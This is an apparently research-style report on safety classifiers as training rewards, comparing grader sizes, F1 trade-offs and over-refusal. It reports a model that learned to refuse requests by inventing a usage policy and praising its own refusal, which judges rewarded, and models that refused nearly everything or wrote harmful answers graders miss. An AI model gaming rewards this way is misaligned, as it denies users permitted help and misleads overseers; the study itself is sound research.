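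By this measure, the model with no safety training beats the one that gave no unsafe answers at all.

The harmonic mean, F1, is low for models that do well on one measure but very badly on the other. In OpenAI's first attempt with human safety data, the trained model refused every acceptable prompt in the evaluation and got a perfect safety score. Its F1 is therefore 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 50. Among models that do fairly well on both measures, however, a percentage point of unsafe answers lowers F1 about as much as a percentage point of over-refusals.

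Many developers would weight unsafe answers and over-refusals differently. Compared with helpful-only training, training on human safety data reduced unsafe answers by 6.4 points and increased over-refusals by 13.4 points. It is the better choice for developers who consider a point of unsafe answers more than about 2.1 times as bad as a point of over-refusals. It is better than rule-based rewards only for those who consider a point of unsafe answers more than about 4.5 times as bad.

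F1 also depends on the mix of prompts. Mu and colleagues define Not-Unsafe as a percentage of all answers, which seems to include answers to acceptable prompts, where the model has little opportunity to be harmful. The helpful-only model's standard error of 1.3 points also suggests this, because it fits a sample of about 350 answers much better than one of 70. If all the unsafe answers were responses to the 70 harmful prompts, the helpful-only model answered about 32% of those prompts unsafely, and the rule-based model about 14%. With unsafe rates calculated this way, F1 would be 80.3 for helpful-only training, 91.7 for human safety data and 91.3 for rule-based rewards, and human safety data would move from last place to first.

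This recalculation is rough, since the 14% amounts to only about ten answers. In an automated test on 790 real user prompts that OpenAI's moderation model had flagged as unsafe, 69% of the helpful-only model's answers were free of disallowed content, compared with 96% for rule-based rewards and nearly 100% for human safety data. The helpful-only model therefore probably does belong in last place, but the near tie between the other two in the recalculation may come from its small sample. The perfect safety score is also uncertain, because zero unsafe answers to 70 harmful prompts is compatible with a true unsafe rate of up to about 4%.

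None of these scores measures how harmful the unsafe answers are. Yuan and colleagues graded severity separately on prompts related to biological weapons. Among unsafe answers, 14.7% of GPT-5's were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for OpenAI's earlier model o3. Two models with the same percentage of unsafe answers could therefore pose different risks.

### Choosing an independent evaluator

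If the same classifier supplies the training reward and evaluates the trained model, the model's harmlessness score will probably be too high, because training has reinforced the harmful answers that the classifier misses. Mazeika and colleagues found several papers that tested methods on the same metric the methods had optimised, and recommended using separate classifiers for evaluation.

The evaluator also shouldn't be closely related to the classifier. In their automated tests, Mu and colleagues used the same yes-or-no judgements that had supplied the reward, but with different prompts and without the fitted weights. They acknowledged that the errors might be correlated and added the human evaluation partly for that reason. The Qwen team used WildGuard and a large Qwen model as evaluators instead of Qwen3Guard. But a model closely related to that large Qwen model helped label Qwen3Guard's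 training data, so the evaluator and the classifier may share some mistakes.

Safety classifiers from different developers can still make the same errors. Before training, Lee and colleagues tested Jev on 267 answers that people had labelled harmful, and Jev confidently rated 30 of them safe. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of those 30, and WildGuard missed 16. If Llama Guard 3's errors were independent of Jev's, it would have missed only about three.

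The choice of evaluator can also change the conclusion. In the WildGuard runs, Lee and colleagues measured how often WildGuard confidently passed a harmful answer, using two other models to decide which answers were harmful. The rate stayed flat with Qwen3Guard as the evaluator but rose in both runs with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. In one run it roughly doubled, from 0.95% to 2.01% of answers to harmful prompts. Most of the answers behind the rise opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such answers unsafe.

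Human judgements are a useful but imperfect check. Two annotators labelled 200 answers from the Jev runs. Of the answers that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had labelled unsafe or controversial, only 13.3% were harmful according to the final human labels. The annotators agreed with each other only slightly more than expected by chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The instructions reviewers receive also affect what their judgements measure. The reviewers who worked for Yuan and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's content policy, so they judged what people outside the company considered harmful, not whether the model followed the policy.

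### Comparing classifiers at equal harmlessness

A developer can usually trade harmlessness for helpfulness without changing the classifier. Mu and colleagues did this by changing the ratio of harmful to acceptable prompts in training. Changing the penalty for a flagged answer should have a similar effect. Comparing just one model trained with each classifier is therefore weak evidence of which classifier is better.

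In the two-action example with a KL coefficient of 1, the model trained with the weak classifier and a penalty of 10 answers 55% of acceptable prompts and 1.3% of harmful ones. With the strong classifier and a penalty of about 7.9, the model also answers 1.3% of harmful prompts, but it answers 95% of acceptable ones. In this comparison, the weak classifier makes the model much less helpful but no less safe.

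With the weak classifier's penalty lowered to about 0.53, the model again answers 95% of acceptable prompts, but it also answers 94% of harmful ones. The weak classifier now greatly reduces safety without reducing helpfulness. Both comparisons are valid, but each tests only one penalty per classifier. A fair test varies the penalty for each classifier and plots the rate of harmful answers against over-refusal. One classifier is clearly better if it produces fewer over-refusals at every level of harmlessness. If the curves cross, the better choice depends on how much harm the developer is willing to accept.

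Random variation between runs makes these trade-off curves hard to draw from a few models. In two Llama runs that used Jev as the classifier and differed only in their random seed, the final success rate of HarmBench attacks was 4.0% for one and 15.3% for the other. Lee and colleagues also found that checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, often differed more from each other within one run than models with different reward setups did at a single checkpoint. Mu and colleagues averaged five checkpoints near the end of training, which smooths out fluctuations within a run but doesn't show how much a second run would differ.

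### Designing a clean capacity experiment

A controlled experiment would use several classifiers from one model family, trained on the same labelled examples under the same content policy, so that they differ only in size. Qwen3Guard, for example, comes in versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each classifier would supply the reward for training a copy of the same starting model.

The larger classifiers would probably be more accurate, which makes it hard to tell whether size itself matters. One solution is to add a large classifier and deliberately weaken it, for instance by training it on fewer examples, until its catch rate and false-alarm rate match those of the smallest classifier. Matching Youden's J alone isn't enough, since classifiers with the same J can have very different false-alarm rates. To separate the effect of the classifier's capacity from the effect of its capacity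 relative to the model being trained, the researchers would repeat the experiment with a trained model of another size.

Every run should use the same prompts in the same mix, and the same training algorithm, number of steps, KL coefficient and reward formula. The controlled comparison by Yuan and colleagues is a good template because they changed only the method of safety training and kept the architecture, the amount of safety training and the rest of the fine-tuning data constant. In a capacity experiment, only the penalty for a flagged answer should vary between runs with the same classifier, because varying it produces that classifier's trade-off curve.

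Testing classifiers of three sizes plus one weakened classifier, each with four penalties and three seeds, takes 48 runs for each trained model. That seems feasible for a well-funded research group at the scale Lee and colleagues used, which was 300 training steps on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

For every run, the researchers should report refusals on harmful and acceptable prompts separately, the rate and severity of harmful answers as judged by at least two independent evaluators, and the helpfulness of the safe answers. They should also measure each classifier's error rates against human labels on the trained model's answers, before and after training. If the weakened large classifier leads to the same results as the small one, accuracy is probably what matters, and a developer could use a small classifier with better training data. If it leads to a more helpful model that is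 equally harmless, size has some further benefit, perhaps because a larger classifier's errors are harder to exploit.

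## What happened when OpenAI varied the size of the grader

The closest published match to that design is a 2024 experiment in which Mu and colleagues trained the same model with graders of four sizes. The trained model was about equally safe with every grader, but it refused fewer acceptable prompts as the grader got larger. This was a side experiment in their paper on rule-based rewards, covered in one paragraph and one graph. The appendix tables help explain the result but also raise doubts about parts of it.

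### How rule-based rewards work

In a rule-based reward, the grader estimates the probability that each of several propositions about an answer is true. OpenAI used 21 propositions, one of which is that the answer is complete and accurate.

A proposition can count for or against an answer, depending on the prompt. A request for criminal advice calls for a hard refusal, which contains only a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A user who asks about methods of suicide should get a soft refusal, which acknowledges the user's emotional state, encourages them to seek help and declines to describe methods. Acceptable prompts call for an ordinary answer. So a complete and accurate response loses reward on a request for criminal advice but earns reward on an acceptable prompt.

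The method also combines the grader's probabilities into probabilities for five broader classes, which range from ideal to disallowed. It estimates the probability that a response is an ideal refusal by multiplying the probabilities of the properties a refusal should have. For example, if the grader gives 0.95 for a statement of inability, 0.9 for an apology and 0.9 for the absence of judgemental language, the product is about 0.77. The method then scales the five class probabilities so that they add up to 1.

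These probabilities are the features of the reward. There are 20 for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for acceptable prompts. The total reward for an answer $c$ to a prompt $p$ is

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

where $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, $\phi_i$ is a feature and $w_i$ is its weight. This makes it a hybrid reward.

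To set the weights, the researchers had a Large model write four answers of different quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a prompt that calls for a hard refusal, these might be a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with the disallowed content. The rules determine which of two answers is better, and fitting then minimises the average hinge loss over all such pairs:

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_a)\big)$$

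Here $c_a$ is the better answer. The loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point.

Fitting the weights can compensate for a grader that barely separates two kinds of answer, but it magnifies the grader's errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the helpfulness model gives a harmful answer 2 points and a refusal 1 point, and that the only feature is the grader's probability that the answer is a refusal. A good grader puts this at 0.05 for the harmful answer and 0.95 for the refusal. The loss is then $2 - 0.9w$, which reaches zero when the weight $w$ is about 2.2. A poor grader that gives 0.45 and 0.55 needs a weight of 20. At that weight, an error of 0.1 in the grader's probability moves the reward by 2 points, twice the gap between the helpfulness scores.

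Fitting so few weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts of each type seem to be enough. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company has used the method since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini.

### Four graders and one trained model

Mu and colleagues call their four model sizes XSmall, Small, Medium and Large. Large is comparable in size to GPT-4. Medium used roughly 0.5% of Large's training compute, Small 0.1% and XSmall 0.001%.

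OpenAI always trained the Medium model in the grader experiment. Dividing each grader's compute by Medium's gives a relative capacity of about 0.002 for XSmall, 0.2 for Small, 1 for Medium and 200 for Large. The models probably differ less in parameter count than in compute, because larger models usually also train on more text.

The researchers kept everything else the same. The helpfulness reward model and the grader that evaluated the trained models were always Large, and every run used the same labels for which prompts the model should refuse. Automated tools, such as a moderation model, produced these labels, which matched human labels for 85% of the prompts marked acceptable, 90% of those marked for hard refusal and 96% of those marked for soft refusal.

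The fixed labels made the grader's task easier than that of a guard model that supplies the whole reward. OpenAI's grader only had to check whether an answer had the right properties for a prompt of a known type, while a guard model has to classify content as harmful or not without such a label. A weak guard model might therefore do more damage than a grader of the same size did here.

### How well each grader judged answers

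| | XSmall | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative capacity (compute) | 0.002 | 0.2 | 1 | 200 |
| Mean accuracy on propositions | 43.78% | 68.05% | 74.84% | 93.63% |
| Ranking errors, hard-refusal prompts | 5.18% | 0.85% | 0.57% | 0.28% |
| Ranking errors, soft-refusal prompts | 23.23% | 3.54% | 1.01% | 0.51% |
| Ranking errors, acceptable prompts | 32.67% | 17.33% | 5.43% | 1.52% |

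Mean accuracy is a plain average over the 21 propositions, measured on the 518 answers the researchers labelled by hand. A ranking error occurs when a flawed answer gets a higher reward than the ideal one. The researchers measured these errors on prompts they had not used to fit the weights, presumably after fitting separate weights for each grader.

Larger graders made fewer ranking errors on every type of prompt. On hard-refusal prompts, the Small grader's error rate was already below 1%, so larger graders could improve very little. On acceptable prompts, the Small grader still got more than one comparison in six wrong, and the error rate kept falling with size up to the Large grader.

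XSmall's mean accuracy of 43.78% is worse than a coin toss, yet the reward built on XSmall still ranked hard refusals correctly in about 95% of comparisons. This is probably because the reward uses the grader's probabilities, not just yes-or-no labels. A grader that gives 0.02 to most answers and 0.10 to harmful ones never flags anything at a cut-off of 0.5, but the reward can still separate the two groups if it gives those probabilities enough weight.

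Accuracy also didn't rise steadily with size on every proposition:

| Proposition | XSmall | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States an inability to comply | 5.64% | 94.41% | 29.07% | 98.29% |
| Adds content beyond a brief refusal | 91.67% | 8.15% | 10.14% | 88.81% |
| Contains disallowed content | 7.36% | 92.52% | 92.90% | 96.87% |
| Responds completely and accurately | 37.02% | 61.81% | 64.64% | 82.90% |

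On 13 of the 21 propositions, the accuracies of XSmall and Small add up to within 1.2 points of 100%. One would expect this if XSmall gave the same response to nearly every answer and Small gave the opposite one. It would be a strange coincidence if both graders were responding to what the answers contained.

If so, Small's 92.52% accuracy on disallowed content means very little. A grader that never flagged anything would score 92.5%, with a Youden's J of 0, if about 7.5% of the 518 answers contained such content. Small's mean accuracy may be higher than XSmall's partly because its constant response happened to be right more often. The ranking errors are better evidence of what each grader could contribute to training.

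### What the trained model did

Mu and colleagues found that over-refusal fell as the grader got larger, while safety stayed roughly constant. The style of hard refusals was good with the smallest grader, worse with the intermediate ones and good again with Large. The researchers plot the results for the smaller graders but don't print the values, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

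The paper gives figures for the run with the Large grader and for some related models. Its headings for safety and over-refusal appear to be swapped, because according to the text, helpful-only reinforcement learning made the model safer, but the column labelled as safety falls from 97.3% to 95.6%. The table below swaps them back and gives the share of acceptable prompts refused instead of the share answered.

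| Medium model | Answers without disallowed content | Acceptable prompts refused | Ideal style on hard-refusal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only training | 84.9% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuned on ideal answers, before reinforcement learning | 89.7% | 10.0% | 56.2% |
| After reinforcement learning with the Large grader | 94.5% | 6.3% | 76.7% |

With the Large grader, the trained model refused about two percentage points more of the acceptable prompts than the helpful-only model did. The standard errors are 1.2 and 1.0 points, so the gap could be due to chance. A very strong grader seems to have made the model safer with little or no increase in over-refusal.

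The middle row suggests another reason safety barely changed with grader size. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on ideal answers that Large had written, so even the runs with XSmall began with a model that gave safe answers almost 90% of the time.

The helpfulness reward model probably improved safety too. In helpful-only training, reinforcement learning raised the share of safe answers from 71.1% to 84.9%, although none of the training data concerned safety. The researchers suggest that the data encouraged politeness, which may go along with safety. A weak grader in this setup only had to preserve the safety that came from elsewhere, so the experiment doesn't show that XSmall could make a model safe by itself.

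### Why a small grader encourages refusals

Refusals are short and formulaic, so even a small grader can usually provide enough information to rank them correctly. Good answers to acceptable prompts vary more, and the grader may need knowledge of the subject to tell whether an answer is complete and accurate. Even the Large grader scored only 82.90% on this proposition, its lowest accuracy on any of the 21 propositions.

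A small grader gives the trained model a much more consistent signal on hard-refusal prompts than on acceptable ones. On hard-refusal prompts, the share of correct comparisons minus the share of wrong ones is 90% for XSmall and 99% for Large. On acceptable prompts, it is 35% for XSmall, 65% for Small, 89% for Medium and 97% for Large. Training used roughly equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, so a small grader reliably rewarded the model for refusing when it should, but only weakly rewarded it for answering acceptable prompts.

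The ranking errors probably cluster on particular topics or kinds of wording, where refusing could earn more reward than answering almost every time. Random errors might only slow training without causing over-refusal, since good answers would still win most comparisons. Refusals learned on harmful prompts would add to the over-refusal by spreading to similar acceptable prompts. The trained model needs a clear reward for answering to counteract this, and a small grader's reward is too unreliable to do that fully.

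This account goes somewhat further than the published data. The error rates combine all flawed answers, including judgemental ones and refusals, so we can't tell from them how often a refusal outranked a good answer. But the account fits the explanation that Mu and colleagues give for the U shape in refusal style. They write that with small graders, refusal seems to be the main behaviour that training encourages, so the model learns to refuse well. With intermediate graders, the model learns to refuse less often but doesn't learn good style. It learns both only with the Large grader.

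Accuracy in judging added content is also U-shaped across grader sizes, which may offer another explanation, though the match may be accidental. An ideal hard refusal adds nothing, and XSmall and Large judged this correctly about 90% of the time, while Small and Medium did so only about 10% of the time. But if XSmall gave nearly the same response to every answer, its high accuracy can't have taught the trained model anything about style.

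The result broadly agrees with the two-action model, in which a weak classifier with a large enough penalty made the trained model refuse acceptable prompts but hardly changed its behaviour on harmful ones. It is not a direct test, though, because the published tables don't give each grader's false-alarm and catch rates, and the reward also penalised flawed refusals, which carry no penalty in the two-action model.

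### Reasons for caution

The evaluation probably favours the run with the Large grader, because in that run the same grader supplied the reward and judged the results. This matters less for over-refusal than for the other measures. Large identified statements of inability with 98.29% accuracy, so a substantial drop in refusals is probably real. The safety result is less certain, because the model may have learned to write harmful answers that Large misses. The good refusal style at the top end of the U is the most doubtful result, because the evaluation scored style with the same propositions that training had rewarded.

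The prompts given to the grader may also have favoured one size. The researchers tuned them by hand on the 518 labelled answers, and OpenAI's *Safety RBR Gold Dataset and Weight Fitting Code* (2024) confirms that they used the same answers to calculate accuracy. The main experiments used Large as the grader, so it would have been natural to tune the prompts for it. XSmall was only 2.03% accurate on insulting language, so reversing its answers would have made it about 98% accurate. Accuracies this low suggest that nobody adapted the prompts or the cut-offs to the smaller models.

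Separate prompts for each size would probably have narrowed the gap. Fine-tuning the small graders for the task, as developers do with guard models, might have narrowed it too. The experiment measures how well general models of different sizes graded with one set of instructions, so it doesn't quite isolate the effect of size.

The experiment also had no grader between Medium and Large, which uses 200 times as much compute as Medium. Ranking errors on acceptable prompts fell from 5.43% with the Medium grader to 1.52% with the Large one, but most of this improvement might already appear at 5 times the trained model's compute, or only at 100 times. Every run trained a Medium model, so the results don't separate the effect of the grader's absolute size from the effect of its size relative to the trained model.

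All four graders came from the same unreleased model family, and the simplified content policy covered only erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. A small grader might have more trouble recognising harmful answers on more technical subjects, such as biology or computer security, so safety might depend more on the grader's size there.

### Extensions since 2024

When OpenAI announced the method, it planned more extensive ablation studies, which change or remove one component at a time. As of October 2026, no replication of the grader-size experiment appears to have been published. Part of it would be easy to repeat because OpenAI released the labelled answers and the code for fitting weights. Other researchers could run a family of open models on the same 518 answers, tune the prompts separately for each size, and see how much of the difference in accuracy remains.

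The nearest extension, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), studies general answer quality rather than safety. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate the scores of gpt-oss-120b, which they treated as a gold standard. These smaller judges then supplied the reward for training three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-120b evaluated the trained models.

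Fine-tuning made the differences in judge size almost disappear on a fixed test set. The researchers measured agreement with gpt-oss-120b by Krippendorff's alpha, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. For judges that gave a score directly, without writing out their reasoning first, the figures were:

| Judge size (parameters) | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
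| 1.7 billion | 8.08 | 83.47 |
| 4 billion | 43.99 | 87.00 |
| 8 billion | 46.29 | 87.83 |
| 14 billion | 41.73 | 87.82 |

This supports the suspicion that OpenAI's small graders did badly partly because nobody had trained them to grade. But the task is different, and the largest Qwen judge is only about 8 times the size of the smallest, while the compute of OpenAI's graders varied by a factor of about 100,000.

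High agreement on fixed answers didn't carry over to training. Models trained with any of these direct judges tended to earn higher and higher scores from the judge while their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell, even when the judge had 14 billion parameters. Training with a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before scoring led to much higher scores from gpt-oss-120b. Liu and colleagues had trained this judge to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. It also used far more computing power per score. They set aside as many GPUs for running the reasoning judges as for training the model. The computation used for each judgement may therefore matter as well as the judge's parameter count.

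The better results were partly illusory. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge learned to refuse requests, invent a usage policy that they supposedly violated, and add an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. gpt-oss-120b gave these outputs high scores. GPT-4.1, the judge for the Arena-Hard benchmark, also preferred them. On creative writing, the Llama model scored 89.6%, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5.

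A larger grader thus doesn't automatically discourage refusals, even though over-refusal fell with grader size in OpenAI's experiment. OpenAI's reward may have been harder to exploit with an invented policy, because it used separate labels for acceptable prompts and the grader checked specifically whether the answer refused. An invented policy wouldn't change the label, and one of the propositions checks for references to policies, which the rules treat as undesirable on every type of prompt.

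## How large the classifier must be relative to the model it trains

No published experiment appears to support a particular ratio between the size of a safety classifier and the size of the model it trains. OpenAI's grader experiment trained a model of the same size in every run, so it can't establish one. The remaining evidence comes from classifier benchmarks, one safety experiment with three very different classifiers, and studies of reward models in other fields. This evidence suggests that the classifier's training data and the size of the trained model may matter as much as the ratio.

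### Why a small classifier might be enough

Recognising harm may generally be easier than answering well, in which case a classifier could be far smaller than the model it trains. For example, a model needs medical knowledge and writing skill to explain how to treat a burn, but a classifier needs much less to label the explanation harmless. The argument is weakest for technical subjects such as chemistry, where recognising harm also takes expert knowledge.

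A result from imitation learning, where a model learns a task by copying an expert, gives the argument some support. In *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), halving the width of the network that supplied the reward lowered the average score only from 4,170 to 4,110, about one standard deviation. Shrinking the network that performed the task lowered the score much more. The networks were tiny, though, and were not language models.

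*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with separate reward models for safety and helpfulness. The safety model had 8 billion parameters, a relative capacity of about 0.11, and the helpfulness model had 70 billion. This split fits the idea that judging harm takes less capacity than judging quality. But the researchers didn't compare safety models of different sizes, so we can't tell whether a larger one would have worked better.

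Benchmarks of guard models also make small classifiers look good. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives average F1 scores for three sizes built from the same model family in the same way:

| Texts to classify | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 88.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 |
| English answers | 82.0 | 83.7 | 83.9 |
| Chinese prompts | 80.8 | 84.6 | 85.1 |
| Chinese answers | 84.9 | 87.3 | 87.1 |
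| Multilingual prompts | 74.8 | 81.6 | 85.0 |
| Multilingual answers | 74.2 | 78.1 | 77.6 |

A reward usually depends on how well the classifier judges answers. At this task, the 4-billion-parameter model does about as well as the 8-billion one, and the smallest model scores only two to four points lower. All three also recognise refusals about equally well, with F1 scores between 89.4 and 90.2 on one benchmark.

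Size matters most for multilingual prompts, mainly those in less common languages. At the stricter of the two settings, the smallest model scores 90.2 on that benchmark's English prompts and the largest scores 92.1. On 30 of the less common languages, they average 72.2 and 83.9. A small guard model might therefore be good enough for training in English but much worse for training in Thai or Swahili.

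Size still isn't decisive, since the 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma scored below the smallest Qwen3Guard on all six averages, not just on English answers.

### Why close benchmark scores don't settle the question

Two classifiers can have the same F1 score and very different false-alarm rates. If half the texts in a test are harmful, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2t}{1 + t + f},$$

where $t$ is the catch rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. A classifier that catches 90% of harmful texts and flags 10% of acceptable ones scores 0.90. So does one that catches 98% and flags 20%. In the two-action model with $h/c$ at 0.15, training with the first classifier leads the model to answer acceptable prompts, while training with the second leads it to refuse them. In both cases it refuses harmful prompts.

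An average also does not show whether errors are random or systematic. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that smaller guard models generally relied more on superficial cues than larger ones from the same family.

Finally, benchmarks measure a judge's accuracy on fixed texts, but a model's answers keep changing during training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested whether this accuracy predicts how useful a judge is for providing rewards. They trained Qwen3 judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict which of two short stories a 32-billion-parameter judge would prefer. They then used the smaller judges to provide the reward for training other models to write stories, and the larger judge to evaluate the results.

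At every size, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on the fixed stories than judges that answered directly. But the direct judges led to better stories in seven of eight matched comparisons, measured at the peak of training. Some partly trained reasoning judges also worked better as rewards than the fully trained, more accurate version. The researchers trained the two kinds of judge with different methods, so the reasoning itself may not have caused the worse results. Liu and colleagues got much better results from a reasoning judge than from direct ones, which suggests the ranking depends on the setup.

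The Qwen team could have run this kind of test for safety with its three guard models, but it reported training with only the 4-billion-parameter one.

### Rewarding distance from the threshold

In *Don't Walk the Line*, Ball and Haupt (2026) ran the only recent safety experiment that swapped the classifier for smaller ones. They studied a system in which the safety classifier supplies the training reward and later filters the model's answers, replacing flagged ones with a refusal. They argue that if training simply rewards answers that pass, the model tends to produce answers that only just pass. The classifier is most likely to be wrong about those answers.

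Their alternative is to reward answers that the classifier can judge confidently, whether as harmless or as harmful. Let $t$ now be the classifier's harm score for an answer and $\tau$ the threshold above which the filter blocks it. Let $U_0(t)$ be the average value of showing an answer with that score and $U_1(t)$ the average value of blocking it. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Showing an answer never becomes more valuable as its score rises.
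- Blocking an answer never becomes less valuable as its score rises.
- The threshold is set optimally, at the score where showing and blocking are equally valuable.

The system shows answers that score below the threshold $\tau$ and blocks those that score above it. The system's value falls or stays level as the score rises to $\tau$, then rises or stays level as the score increases further, so it is lowest at the threshold.

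The two sides are not equally good. Suppose the score $t$ is the true probability of harm, showing a good answer is worth 1, showing a harmful one is worth $-1$, and blocking is worth 0. The value of showing an answer is then $1 - 2t$. The system's value is 1 at a score of 0, falls to 0 at 0.5, and stays at 0 for higher scores because the filter blocks those answers. A clearly harmful answer is therefore worth no more to the system than a borderline one, and much less than a clearly harmless one.

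The reward nevertheless treats the two sides alike:

$$R = u + |t - 0.5|$$

Here $u$ is a helpfulness score from an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The second term is 0.48 whether an answer's harm score is 0.02 or 0.98, so only a difference in $u$ can rank the harmless answer higher.

Ball and Haupt trained four models with GRPO, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 2 as the classifier. The 7,880 training prompts were 4,000 jailbreaks, 3,000 ordinary instructions and 880 harmful questions. GPT-4.1 rated the answers that passed the filter from 1 to 4 for helpfulness and from 0 to 3 for harmfulness. Blocked answers got the lowest score on both. The table shows how the ratings changed with the full reward and with a guard-only version that leaves out $u$.

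| Trained model | Relative capacity of classifier | Helpfulness, full reward | Harmfulness, full reward | Helpfulness, guard-only | Harmfulness, guard-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 16 | +0.13 | −0.09 | −0.73 | −0.25 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1.1 | +0.03 | −0.15 | +0.03 | −0.17 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.9 | +0.03 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.05 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.6 | −0.05 | −0.11 | +0.04 | −0.09 |

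The worst result came from the run where the classifier was largest relative to the trained model. With the guard-only reward, the smallest model learned to refuse nearly everything, and its helpfulness on ordinary instructions fell from 3.14 to 1.24. Ball and Haupt think the model was too small to optimise the reward properly. It may also have been too poor at telling harmful prompts from ordinary ones to refuse only the harmful ones.

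The larger models kept their helpfulness even with the guard-only reward, possibly in part because Llama Guard 2 already gave confident scores to 99% or more of their answers to ordinary instructions. The reward for those answers was almost the same before and after training, so there was little pressure to change them. These models became less helpful on openly harmful prompts, by 0.11 to 0.18 points.

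The classifier's contribution is less clear than the table suggests. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on $u$ alone, with no safety classifier, gave scores of 2.76 for helpfulness and 0.03 for harmfulness. The guard-only reward gave 2.75 and 0.03. Doubling the weight of the classifier term in the full reward also changed almost nothing.

Ball and Haupt also tried rewarding clearly harmful answers to harmful prompts, on the theory that the filter would catch them. The filter blocked far more answers, 305 instead of 33 for the 14-billion-parameter model, but it still missed some. Harmfulness rose for all but the smallest model, and all four became less helpful.

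### Three classifiers and one trained model

For the classifier comparison, Ball and Haupt trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the guard-only reward and three different classifiers.

| Classifier | Relative capacity | Helpfulness before and after | Harmfulness before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2, 8 billion | 1.1 | 2.72 → 2.75 | 0.19 → 0.03 |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 0.29 | 2.99 → 2.10 | 0.46 → 0.11 |
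| Granite, 125 million | 0.02 | 3.02 → 2.71 | 0.50 → 0.14 |

Both small classifiers made the trained model safer and less helpful, as the two-action model predicts for a weak classifier. But classifier size alone can't explain the loss of helpfulness, which was 0.89 with ShieldGemma and only 0.31 with Granite, which is one-sixteenth the size of ShieldGemma.

The harmfulness scores are also hard to compare. The same untrained model scores 0.19, 0.46 or 0.50 because the evaluation filters each run's answers with that run's own classifier, and the small classifiers let more harmful answers through. Harmfulness fell the most in the runs with small classifiers, but it started and ended higher there. We can't tell how much of the remaining harm comes from worse training and how much from weaker filtering. Judging all three trained models without a filter would have separated the two.

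The Granite model also differs from Llama Guard in more than size. It detects hate, abuse and profanity, so it would probably give a low score to politely worded instructions for a burglary. If most answers score close to 0 whatever they contain, the reward hardly distinguishes between them. That could explain why Granite reduced helpfulness less than ShieldGemma did, but nobody has tested this.

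Several other features of the experiment limit what it can tell us about size:

- The three classifiers come from different companies, which trained them on different data with different definitions of harm.
- All of them used a threshold of 0.5, although their scores may not be equally well calibrated and the theorem assumes an optimal threshold.
- Answers stopped at 96 tokens, or roughly 70 words. A refusal fits easily into that space, but a detailed answer, whether helpful or harmful, often doesn't.
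- Each result comes from a single training run.

The measured change in helpfulness also depends on the judge. Among the guard-only models trained with Llama Guard 2, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 0.03 points of helpfulness when GPT-4.1 judged it but lost 0.24 when Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Under Gemini, only the 14-billion-parameter model still improved on both harmlessness and helpfulness. So even Llama Guard 2, which has 8 billion parameters, may reduce helpfulness.

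*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) reports another substitution, which changed the safety reward model's type but not specifically its size. The resulting models lay on the same trade-off curve between safety and refusals as before, but covered less of it. A replacement classifier might therefore narrow the range of trade-offs a developer can reach without worsening those that remain.

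### What size does in other fields

Cleaner comparisons exist outside safety. In the story-writing experiment, Raychev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with judges of different sizes. Among judges that answered directly, the stories kept improving as the judge grew larger than the trained model, up to the largest judge at 14 billion parameters, a relative capacity of 3.5. The effect of size was less regular for reasoning judges. Training a 4-billion-parameter direct judge for its task also raised the stories' peak rating from 476 to 961.

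Three studies in other areas point the same way:

- In *Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model that reasons about images learned when to use tools. One of its scores rose from 69.1 before training to 80.1 with a reward model of 7 billion parameters, 85.9 with 14 billion and 88.0 with 32 billion.
- In *PromptEcho* (2026), an image generator improved its net win rate by 18.3 percentage points with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and by 26.8 points with a 32-billion one. The training data and settings were identical.
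- In *rePIRL* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model did worse at mathematics when its reward model had 1.5 billion parameters instead of 3 billion, although it still beat the baseline methods.

A larger reward model helped in all these cases, and reaching the size of the trained model seems to have no special effect. In the tool-use study, each increase in size brought a smaller gain than the one before.

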